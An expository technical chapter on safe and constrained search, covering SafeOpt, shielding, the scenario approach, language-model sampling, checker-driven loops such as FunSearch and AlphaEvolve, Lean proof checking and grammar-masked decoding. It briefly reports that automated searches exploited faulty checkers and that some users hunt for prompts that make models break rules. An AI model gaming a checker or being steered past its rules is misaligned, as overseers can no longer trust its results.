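Sometimes nobody knows where the boundary of the acceptable region is, and a trial outside it does harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm for this situation. One of its examples is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. The therapist is looking for electrode settings that activate the leg muscles, but can only find them by trying settings on the patient, and bad ones are often painful.

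SafeOpt looks for the setting x that maximizes an unknown function f, such as muscle activity. (In g12, lower is better.) It tries one setting at a time and gets a noisy measurement of f(x). Every setting it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold.

Sui and colleagues call this task hopeless without assumptions about f. They assume that the user knows at least one safe setting to start from, and that similar settings have similar values. The second assumption takes two forms. One is a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance, like the reactor's 5 degrees per step of the dial. The other is a bound on f's *norm*, a single number for the whole function that grows as f swings more widely and more rapidly.

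The algorithm also uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts f at every setting, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near earlier trials and large far from them. Each round has four steps:

1. For every setting, the program computes an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is a number that controls the width. It keeps only the part of the interval that agrees with earlier rounds.
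2. It extends the safe set. A new setting joins if the lower end of the interval at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
3. It picks out the safe settings worth trying. These are the possible *maximisers*, which could turn out to be the best in the safe set, and the possible *expanders*, which could make new settings safe if their value is as high as the interval allows.
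4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval, and updates the model with the result.

Suppose a dial has twelve settings, the threshold is 50 and f changes by at most 5 per step. After a few trials, the interval at setting 4 runs from 62 to 66. Two steps away, f can't be lower than 52, so settings 2 to 6 are safe. Three steps away, it could be 47, so the program can't try settings 1 and 7 yet. The widest interval in the safe set is at setting 6, from 52 to 76. Setting 6 could be the best one, and trying it could show that more settings are safe, so the program tries it. If the interval there narrows to 66 to 72, the program can add settings 7, 8 and 9 to the safe set, because 66 − 15 = 51.

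If the assumptions hold and β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ every trial in the run is safe. Under the same conditions, after a finite number of trials the program finds a setting within ε of the best one it can reach safely. The user chooses δ and ε. Because δ covers the whole run, not each trial, the risk doesn't build up as the van's did over a million trips.

SafeOpt can miss the best safe setting if an unsafe gap separates it from the starting point. When the Lipschitz bound implies that a setting is safe, it implies the same for every setting closer to the measured one, so the safe set cannot expand across the gap. On a problem like g12, SafeOpt would stay in the sphere where it started. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same information and measurement accuracy could establish that any setting beyond SafeOpt's reach is safe.

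One test of SafeOpt used recordings of 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. A standard algorithm that ignores the safety threshold soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings it could reach. In a test with film ratings, where a below-average rating counted as unsafe, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to flying robots, starting from a controller already known to be safe.

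SafeOpt is practical only for a few variables because it works through a finite list of settings. With 50 values per variable, two variables give 2,500 settings and ten give about 10^17. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) notes that versions of such methods that scale to more variables give up the rigorous guarantee.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on β, and the correct β depends on the function's norm, which the user rarely knows. The theoretical confidence intervals are also often so wide that the search can't certify any new points as safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of set β by rule of thumb instead.

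To see how much this matters, they generated a test function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. They used the correct Lipschitz constant in every run and set δ to 0.01 for the theoretical intervals, a setting that allows unsafe trials in about 100 of the runs.

| How SafeOpt set its intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Theoretical β, correct norm of 10 | 0 |
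| Theoretical β, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Fixed β = 2 | 2,862 |

These figures come from a single function. In a separate test on 100 functions, Fiedler and colleagues checked how often the interval with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function. It failed on 27 per cent of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the shortcut may work well for one function and fail most of the time for another.

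The value of β must be right from the start, because adjusting it until the failures stop, as engineers ordinarily would, allows the very failures the method has to prevent. Assuming a very high norm doesn't work either, because the intervals become so wide that the search gets stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as they rely on a bound on the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm that estimates the norm from data, and proves a safety guarantee for that algorithm.

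Fiedler and colleagues instead removed the norm from the safety check. In their version, a new setting is safe if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h,

where y is a measured value and E the largest possible measurement error. On the dial, a reading of 66 at setting 6 with an error of at most 2 makes settings 7 and 8 safe, because 66 − 2 − 10 = 54. Setting 9 would give 49, so it has to wait. The Gaussian process now only decides which of the safe settings to try next. If its predictions are wrong, the search may be slow, but it won't make an unsafe trial.

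Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that this version explores well, although it did in their experiments. It also still requires L and E. We can't estimate L from trials because those trials would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* suggests estimating it from a simulation, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

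This caution is unnecessary if a crashed trial wastes time but does no damage. For such experiments, the same review describes simpler methods. The engineer can give each crashed run a fixed bad score, or train a classifier to predict which settings will crash. The search then locates the boundary by crossing it a few times.

### Rules for sequences of decisions

SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate event, but a delivery robot makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Researchers describe such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count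 for less, with the reward at step t weighted by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d,

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t the cost, and E the average over everything that chance decides.

The constraint allows collisions up to an average limit. Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one earns a reward of 10 per trip but causes 0.3 collisions on average, while the long one earns 7 and causes none. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, the best policy takes the short route on one trip in three. This earns 8 per trip on average and causes 0.1 collisions, the most the constraint allows.

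An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. One collision on every tenth trip and a hundred collisions on every thousandth trip both average 0.1 per trip. If a trip scores 1 when anything goes wrong and 0 otherwise, and later steps aren't discounted, then limiting the average limits the probability that something goes wrong on a trip, which is a chance constraint. To rule out violations altogether, the limit has to be zero. Curcio and colleagues point out that the prominent learning algorithms for such problems keep violations below a threshold and are not designed to eliminate them.

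*Shielding* aims for zero rule violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a separate program, the shield, which keeps a learning algorithm from taking actions that could break a rule. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The engineer also supplies a simplified model of the environment, which lists the states that may follow each action. Another program then builds the shield automatically from the rule and the model.

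A small example shows how a shield can look ahead. A robot moves along a row of squares numbered from 0, and must not fall down the staircase at square 0. Each move takes it one square left or right, but it could slide one square further. Square 1 is icy, so any move from there could end on the stairs. The program first marks square 0 as forbidden, then keeps marking squares from which every move could end on a marked square, until there are none left to add. In this example, that adds only square 1. The shield blocks every move that could end on a marked square, so the robot can't move left from square 2 or 3. It can move left from square 4, because even if it slides, it reaches only square 2, where it can turn back. A program that looked only one move ahead would allow a left move from square 3, which could leave the robot on the ice with no safe move.

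The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so the algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. In most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield even improved learning. The shield's main weakness is that somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which states. If the robot can slide two squares and the model assumes it can slide only one, the shield lets it move left from square 4 and slide onto the ice. A system can also have far too many states to go through one by one. Ten quantities that can each take 100 values give 10^20 states.

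A constrained Markov decision process doesn't require such a model in advance, because a learning algorithm can estimate costs from experience. But that experience includes violations, so training has to happen in a simulator or another setting where violations do little harm.

### Constraints that depend on chance

A chance constraint allows a candidate to violate the rule with probability at most ε. The *scenario approach* finds candidates that satisfy such a constraint without calculating the violation probability. The engineer collects N independent examples of the random quantities and looks for the best candidate that satisfies the rule in all of them.

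Suppose the courier wants to reserve as little of the van's capacity as possible for the rain that the cardboard soaks up. The smallest reserve that covers all N recorded trips is the largest amount of rain soaked up on any of them. This reserve is too small for more than 1 per cent of trips only if none of the recorded trips was among the wettest 1 per cent. The probability of that is at most 0.99^N, which falls below one in a million at N = 1,375.

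The approach extends to any number of variables if the problem is *convex*. This means that for each example, any mixture of two acceptable candidates is also acceptable, and that the objective has no local minima in which a search could get stuck. At most d examples then determine the solution to a problem with d variables, and removing any other example would change nothing. The probability that the violation probability of the solution exceeds ε is at most

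Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of N. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)^N, as in the courier's case. To keep the sum below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d).

For 10 variables, a violation probability of 1 per cent and δ of one in a million, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 examples. The formula overestimates the number needed, and calculating the sum itself shows that about 3,260 are enough.

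Setting ε = 0.01 means the rule may fail in one future case out of a hundred. The other probability, δ, is the chance that the collected examples were so unrepresentative that the rule fails more often than that. At this ε, making δ a thousand times smaller takes only 1,382 more examples, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies the total number of examples by ten.

The engineer needs only independent examples from the distribution, not a formula for it, and N doesn't depend on the number of sources of uncertainty. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the approach to get confidence intervals for a safe search under different kinds of measurement noise.

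Without convexity, more than d examples may determine the solution, and the formula no longer applies. The engineer can instead choose a candidate by any method and then test it on 1,375 fresh examples. If it passes them all, its violation probability is at most 1 per cent, with the same one-in-a-million chance of error. This holds for any number of variables because the test examples were not used to choose the candidate.

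Curcio and colleagues' SMC-ES works along these lines. It uses an evolution strategy to search for a policy, here a neural network that controls a simulated robot. It then tests the policy statistically in random situations, and any in which the policy breaks a rule go back into the search. A certificate of this kind only limits the probability that the policy breaks a rule, and only in the simulator, although Curcio and colleagues describe their policy for a humanoid robot as one that never falls.

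### What the guarantees rest on

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify a policy as safe in an unknown environment without assumptions about the environment's structure. The methods in this section make different assumptions, but an engineer should check five conditions before relying on any of them.

- The checker has to be cheap. Finding one point in the twenty-dimensional ball takes 41 million checks on average. At a microsecond each, that is 41 seconds. If each check is an hour-long simulation, it is more than 4,000 years.
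- The boundary has to be known, or at least smooth. A shield needs a model that includes everything that can happen, and SafeOpt needs a limit on how fast the function changes. If a tiny change to a candidate can turn a good result into a disaster, no useful limit exists.
- The search needs a safe start. SafeOpt can't begin without one, and a shield can't help a robot that is already on the ice. Rejection sampling and the scenario approach do without this condition because they don't have to carry out unacceptable candidates.
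- The distribution has to stay the same. If the courier recorded 1,375 trips in a dry summer, they guarantee nothing about November. Safe search has a similar problem when a machine wears out, because old measurements no longer describe it. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, some algorithms model such changes over time, and others delete old data.
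- The dimension has to be modest. Rejection sampling can become hopeless at twenty variables, and SafeOpt's list of settings becomes unmanageable even sooner. The scenario approach copes much better, since the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but a problem with a million variables would still require about 100 million examples at a violation probability of 1 per cent.

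## In what sense does a language model search, and how large is its space?

A language model writes a reply by sampling one token after another from its next-token distributions. While doing so, it doesn't optimise an objective, compare finished replies, or change tokens it has already added.

Even a system that always takes the most probable token may not find the most probable text. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. "No" has probability 0.3, and one continuation follows it with probability 0.9. The system picks "Yes" and ends with a text of probability 0.06, although a text that starts with "No" has probability 0.27.

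Search does happen around this sampling step. Training is a search over the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its distributions, and it is over before the user types a prompt. In *best-of-n* selection, a program draws n replies to the same prompt, scores them and keeps the best, which is plain random search. If the acceptable mass is 0.2, ten draws contain at least one acceptable reply 89 per cent of the time, but that only helps if the scoring can pick it out. In an *agent loop*, the model proposes an action such as editing a file, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the prompt for the next proposal. (Some models also try several approaches in writing before they answer. The text then records a search, though each token in it is still a single draw.)

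People often design the loop themselves and use the model only for proposals. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the agent runs the search and a separate verifier scores the results. Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, gives a mathematical description of loops that generate, filter and refine candidates. A *safety envelope* lists the permitted moves from each state, and every other move has weight zero, like the moves to K that the courier's sampler rejected. A tighter envelope leaves fewer paths, so reaching a solution may take more steps.

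In Song's experiments, however, the envelope came from the models' own behaviour. One experiment recorded 34,651 steps between mathematical formulas and kept those that made up more than 10 per cent of the steps from a given formula. Such an envelope describes what the system usually does, so somebody would still have to decide which steps are acceptable. Only about 2 per cent of the formulas were on a path that led back to its start. A Markov chain sampler gets its frequencies right by returning to the same candidates many times, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to a search like this one.

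### Counting the texts

All possible outputs form a tree. The prompt is the root, and every node has one branch for each token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5 outputs of one token, 10^10 of two and 10^15 of three. The number of outputs with 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English, is

(10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

With a vocabulary of ten thousand, the order of magnitude Baptista and colleagues gave, the size of the space would be 10^4,000. The courier had about 10^6 loads to choose from.

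Nearly all of these outputs are gibberish, but even without the gibberish the space is too large to check exhaustively. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10^1,000 outputs. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

Prompts can be longer still because users paste in whole documents. There are 10^500,000 possible prompts of 100,000 tokens. Each one defines its own distribution over outputs, and the acceptable set also depends on the prompt, whereas the courier's problem had only one of each. For example, "Yes" may be the right answer to "May I park here?" when the prompt describes an empty car park, but the wrong one when it describes a fire lane. Measuring the acceptable mass for one prompt therefore doesn't give its value for any other.

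A small change to the prompt can have a large effect. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) asked AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write search programs, to find small sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it didn't reach the best known size. When they ran the experiment again and told it that a set of that size was possible, it immediately found smaller sets than before, and eventually several of that size.

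### Why almost no text has probability zero

The model first computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), summed over all tokens j.

Since e^z is positive for every finite z, every token gets a probability above zero. If "purple" scores 20 points below "Yes", and "Yes" has probability 0.6, then "purple" has probability 0.6 × e^−20, or about one in a billion. The probability of a whole text is a product of such numbers, so it is above zero too. The support therefore contains every text up to the length limit, including every unacceptable one. (A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds e^z to zero for a token about 104 points below the top score, but that gap has no fixed connection with the token's meaning.)

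These tiny probabilities matter because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million at each step. The chance of drawing one of them is then one in a thousand per step, so an output of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The usual remedy is to cut off unlikely tokens before each draw. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) calls this perhaps the most popular family of sampling techniques. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. As *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines it, nucleus sampling sets the probability of every token outside the set to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. This is the same calculation as for the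 conditional target, applied to a single token. However, the set depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on their meaning.

Suppose the question about parking concerns a fire lane, and the model still gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Perhaps" 0.1. Top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 both drop "Perhaps". Rescaling then raises the probability of the wrong answer, "Yes", from 0.6 to 0.67.

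The cut can also remove good tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 drops all other continuations, including "was". *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) describes newer rules that adapt better to the model's confidence. Min-p makes the cutoff depend on the top token's probability, and top-nσ measures the distance between scores in standard deviations. But these rules also use only scores and probabilities. A different technique removes tokens that would break a grammar.

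Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a suitably set probability threshold guarantees that every token drawn has a probability above zero in the true distribution, which the model approximates. The threshold necessarily also discards some tokens that the true distribution allows. The guarantee protects against nonsense, but the true distribution also includes lies, insults and instructions for making weapons, because people write those too. Truncation also leaves a very large space. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each step (k = 50) still allows about 10^1,699 outputs of 1,000 tokens.

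### A model that proposes and a program that checks

The older methods carry over well when the model only supplies proposals and a program can check each one exactly. An early example is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used on open problems in mathematics. It is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are short computer programs, and a language model produces the offspring. Each round has four steps:

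1. FunSearch picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1.
2. The model writes version 2.
3. An evaluator runs the new program. It discards the program if it takes too long, uses too much memory or produces an invalid result, and otherwise gives it a score.
4. The scored program goes into the database.

Step 3 applies the death penalty, since the evaluator doesn't measure how badly a program failed. The model's weights don't change, so all the progress comes from selection and the changing prompt.

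One of the problems was to find the largest possible *cap set*. There are 3^8, or 6,561, lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3^1,600, or about 10^763.

Instead of writing out the lists, the model wrote a function that assigns each list a priority. The researchers supplied the rest of the program, a fixed *skeleton* that starts with an empty selection and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. As with the random keys for the cable network, any priorities lead to a valid cap set. FunSearch found one with 512 lists, more than anyone had found before. To check such a set, a program can go through its 130,816 pairs, work out the one list that would complete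 each pair to a forbidden triple, and see whether that list is in the set. This takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Finding the set was much harder. The experiments used about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files of code, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent and improved on it for about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for methods that can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices was 49, set in 1969. The evaluator rounded every entry in the candidate solution to a whole or half number so that it could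 test for an exact solution instead of a close approximation.

Selection contributed a lot to these results. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same initial program every time, instead of the best programs so far, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. Scoring also matters. In Georgiev and colleagues' work on a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between the cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than counting the touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity. A penalty has the same advantage over the death penalty. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to matrices that should contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns.

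Google also uses one of the functions evolved by AlphaEvolve in its data centres, to rank the machines that could run a computing job. Before the ranking, the scheduler rules out every machine that is unavailable or lacks the capacity, so even a bad ranking can't assign a job to a machine that can't run it. According to Novikov and colleagues, the function recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused.

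Other software is harder to check. When AlphaEvolve rewrote a component that many language models use, the evaluator compared the new code with the old on random inputs. Such tests can reveal errors but can't rule them out, so human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

### Machine-checked proofs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because a proof is either valid or not, and they saw no way to give partial credit for a failed attempt. Proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, partly solve this problem by checking a proof as it develops. In the loop described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Lean displays the *proof state*, which lists the available assumptions and what remains to be proved. The model proposes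 a step, and Lean either rejects it or displays the new state. If the assumption is a = b and the goal is b = a, one step that reverses the equation finishes the proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the complete proof.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two such systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean code to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Some proofs are now too long for any person to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the help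 of the company's model Claude. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Lean's kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the statement people care about. Suppose someone means to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the original question would remain open. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, passes Lean's checks, but mathematicians disagree about whether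 it answers the original question. *AIProver* (2026), which covers the translation of ordinary proofs into Lean, has a separate judge check whether the formal proof follows the strategy of the original without new assumptions.

Formal checking also isn't available for every result. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to translate one proof about AlphaEvolve's constructions into Lean, but the proofs for the four-dimensional version were too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked those by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that, in general, AI-made mathematics needs a proof that either a computer has confirmed or a human expert has certified.

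### When each check takes a laboratory

In biology, a check can take far longer, because finding out whether a protein works may require an experiment. A protein is a chain of building blocks that can be written as a sequence of letters. A useful sequence has to be biologically possible and often has to contain particular patterns. *LLMs are Highly-Constrained Biophysical Sequence Optimizers* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loop for such slow checks. The model generates, ranks and improves candidates without access to the checker. Only the 2,000 most promising go to the checker, and the model trains on the results before the next round.

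Chen and colleagues tested the loop on an artificial problem with sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, which gives about 10^48 candidates. Some sequences were impossible and scored minus infinity. The others scored according to how much of each of four required patterns they contained, so a sequence with three complete patterns and three quarters of the fourth scored 0.75. Three versions of the loop, each training the model differently, found better sequences than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. One version found a perfect sequence within 24,000 checks, of which the first 10,000 were starting data from the evolutionary algorithm.

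This result is promising for problems with few checks, but the test used a formula as its checker rather than a laboratory. The model's own ranking is also an imperfect substitute for a check. Chen and colleagues found that its predictions were moderately miscalibrated and that it sometimes collapsed into producing very similar sequences.

### What an exact checker makes unnecessary

The safe and constrained searches described earlier depended on a checker that was easy to run, a known or smooth boundary, a safe starting point, a fixed distribution and a modest number of dimensions. A loop like FunSearch relies heavily on the checker and can mostly do without the rest.

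It doesn't need a smooth boundary. Changing a single character can turn a valid program into one that crashes, but the evaluator finds this out by running it. A safe start is unnecessary too, provided the programs run in isolation, because a bad candidate then only wastes computing time. Nor does the distribution have to stay the same. It changes in every round, along with the prompt, but the 512 lists form a cap set no matter how the model came to propose them. (The quality of a solution can still depend on a distribution. Google tested its scheduling function on recent workloads that had played no part in the search.)

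The space has an enormous number of dimensions, but the loop needs only one good candidate, and the model's proposals are far better than uniform random draws. A short program can also describe a very large object. One FunSearch program of only a few lines generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors. The search can still fail, and 136 of the 140 cap-set runs fell short of the record, but those runs did no harm.

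The arrangement depends on a correct checker, and Georgiev and colleagues saw searches exploit faulty checkers. It also provides only the weakest of the three guarantees, that the final result will be acceptable.

### What conversation loses

In an open-ended conversation, every reply that reaches the user is a final result. A chatbot that gave one excellent answer in 140 attempts would be useless, though that success rate would be good enough for a mathematical search. The size of the space also matters much more in conversation than in mathematical search, because the rule has to hold for whichever of the 10^5,000 outputs the model draws, after any of the 10^500,000 prompts.

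Many rules, such as the one against helping somebody make a bomb, also have no exact checker. Without one, the other conditions matter again, and conversation doesn't meet them. A small change in wording can make a safe sentence unsafe. "Do not mix these two cleaners" and "Do mix these two cleaners" differ by one word, but following the second could poison someone. SafeOpt could infer that a setting was safe from a nearby measurement, but the safety of one sentence doesn't show that a sentence one token away is also safe.

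Even a refusal isn't an acceptable starting point for every prompt. "I can't help with that" contains no dangerous instructions, but it is a bad answer to someone who asks what to do for a choking child. And without smoothness, the search has no way to work outwards from a refusal to more useful replies.

The distribution of prompts changes as well. People ask new questions, and each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Some users also look for prompts that make the model break its rules. Rain falls regardless of whether it would overload the van, so the courier could estimate its effect from past trips.

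A program can check some rules in a conversation exactly. It can enforce the 200-word limit, for example, by drawing another reply whenever one is too long. If 95 per cent of replies to a prompt are short enough, this takes 1.05 draws on average.

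## Can a rule be enforced while the text is being generated?

A program can enforce some rules while a model is still producing its reply by removing every next token that would break them. This method is called *masking*. Like the encodings that produce only valid delivery routes, it never generates an unacceptable candidate, so there is nothing to reject or repair. It is mainly used for output that other software has to read, where one missing bracket can make the whole reply unusable. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that commercial providers have deployed it widely.

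### How a parser limits the next token

An engineer first describes the acceptable texts with a *grammar*, a set of rules for building them from smaller pieces. For example, two rules define nested lists of numbers such as (4,(7,2)). A list consists of an opening bracket, one or more items separated by commas, and a closing bracket. An item is a number or another list. A *schema* is a similar description for JSON, a common format for exchanging data. It might require a field named "answer" that contains a number.

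A *parser* is a program that reads a text from left to right and keeps track of its place in the grammar. After reading `(4,(7`, it has recorded two open lists and a number that may not be finished. The next character can be another digit, a comma or a closing bracket. A letter would be invalid, and so would the end marker, because both lists are still open.

Masking uses the parser at every step:

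1. The model computes a logit for every token, as usual.
2. The parser finds the tokens that keep the text completable. A token passes if the text so far plus that token is the beginning of at least one valid text. The end marker passes only if the text is already valid.
3. The program replaces the logit of every other token with minus infinity. The softmax function turns this into a probability of exactly zero and rescales the rest.
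4. The program draws a token, and the parser moves to its new place in the grammar.

Step 2 looks ahead like the shield that kept the robot off the ice. A valid ending always remains possible, and the text can end only when it is valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves from these two facts that every text that reaches the end marker satisfies the grammar. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the prompt, so it holds even if the model is badly trained or the user is trying to make it break the rule.

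Alpay and Senturk also prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always produce the same mask, although one may take far more work. Their example is the set of all strings of the letters a and b, where the mask always allows both letters. If the grammar adds one letter at a time, the parser does a fixed amount of work per letter. If the grammar builds strings by joining two shorter ones, a parser that records every possible way of splitting the text has to add 499,500 new splits at the thousandth letter.

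### When the output can still be invalid

The proof covers only texts that reach the end marker. Most systems also stop after a fixed number of tokens, and a text cut off at (4,(7 is invalid. The grammar does not prevent this, because it lets the model keep adding digits or opening brackets forever. An engineer can build the length limit into the parser, so that it forbids a new bracket when there is no longer room to close it, but the parser then has to work out how many tokens the shortest ending needs.

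Another difficulty is that tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. A single token may contain the end of one unit and the start of the next, and the parser has to check all of it. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, point out that an earlier method could accept a long token that begins validly and ends invalidly. Their system generates a program piece by piece. If the last token runs past the end of a piece, the system removes it and requires the next token to start with the part that fit. This step, called *token healing*, lets the model draw the same long token again if the next piece allows it.

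The same system has to detect when a piece is complete. The pattern "one or more digits" matches 4, 42 and 421, so a match doesn't show that the number is finished, and models hardly ever produce an end marker in the middle of a program. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore include the symbol that follows the number, such as a closing bracket, in the pattern, and the model ends the number by choosing that symbol.

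A parser can also be too strict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, tested masks that block type errors, such as using a word where the program needs a number. The model StarCoder2 solved 56.7 per cent of one set of programming tasks without masking and 52.1 per cent with it. A correct program should pass the type check, so the researchers attribute the loss to limitations of the checker.

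### Why masking changes the probabilities

A text can satisfy the grammar and still come from the wrong distribution. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits, of which 17 are valid, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model is equally likely to draw 0 or 1 for each digit, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The acceptable mass is therefore 17/32, and under the conditional target each valid string has probability 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

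Masking allows both digits at the first step, so half the generated strings start with 0. After a 0, the parser forbids 1 at every step, so the string can only become 00000. Its probability is 1/2, which is 8.5 times the correct value. The other 16 strings split the remaining half equally, at 1/32 each.

The error comes from the rescaling. The last four zeros each had probability 1/2 in the original model, and masking raises each of them to 1. For a whole text y, the masked probability is

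q(y) = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T),

where α_t is the acceptable mass at step t, the total probability of the tokens that the parser allows there. For 00000, the product is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16. For the other valid strings it is 1. The conditional target divides all valid texts by the same number, 17/32, which preserves the ratios between them. Masking divides each text by a different number, and this favours texts that pass through steps where the parser forbids most of the probability.

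Li and colleagues found a practical example in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix, and the model has to complete the name of the function. It gives a probability of 57 per cent to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in the installed version, 19 per cent to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 per cent to `matrix_power`, which calculates something else. The replacement is the best valid answer. But other valid names begin with "matrix", so the mask allows that token, and the model draws it 60 per cent of the time. By the time the parser forbids "rank", the model has already written "matrix_" and can't change it. Masking therefore gives `matrix_power` a probability of 58 per cent.

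### The exact correction

To avoid the error, the program has to know how likely each allowed token is to lead to an acceptable text. Let h be the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, ends with an acceptable text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token v given that the text turns out acceptable is

p(v | acceptable) = p(v) × h(after v) / h(before v).

In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 before the first digit. After a 0, the next four digits all have to be 0, so h is 1/16. After a 1, every continuation is valid, so h is 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is

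1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

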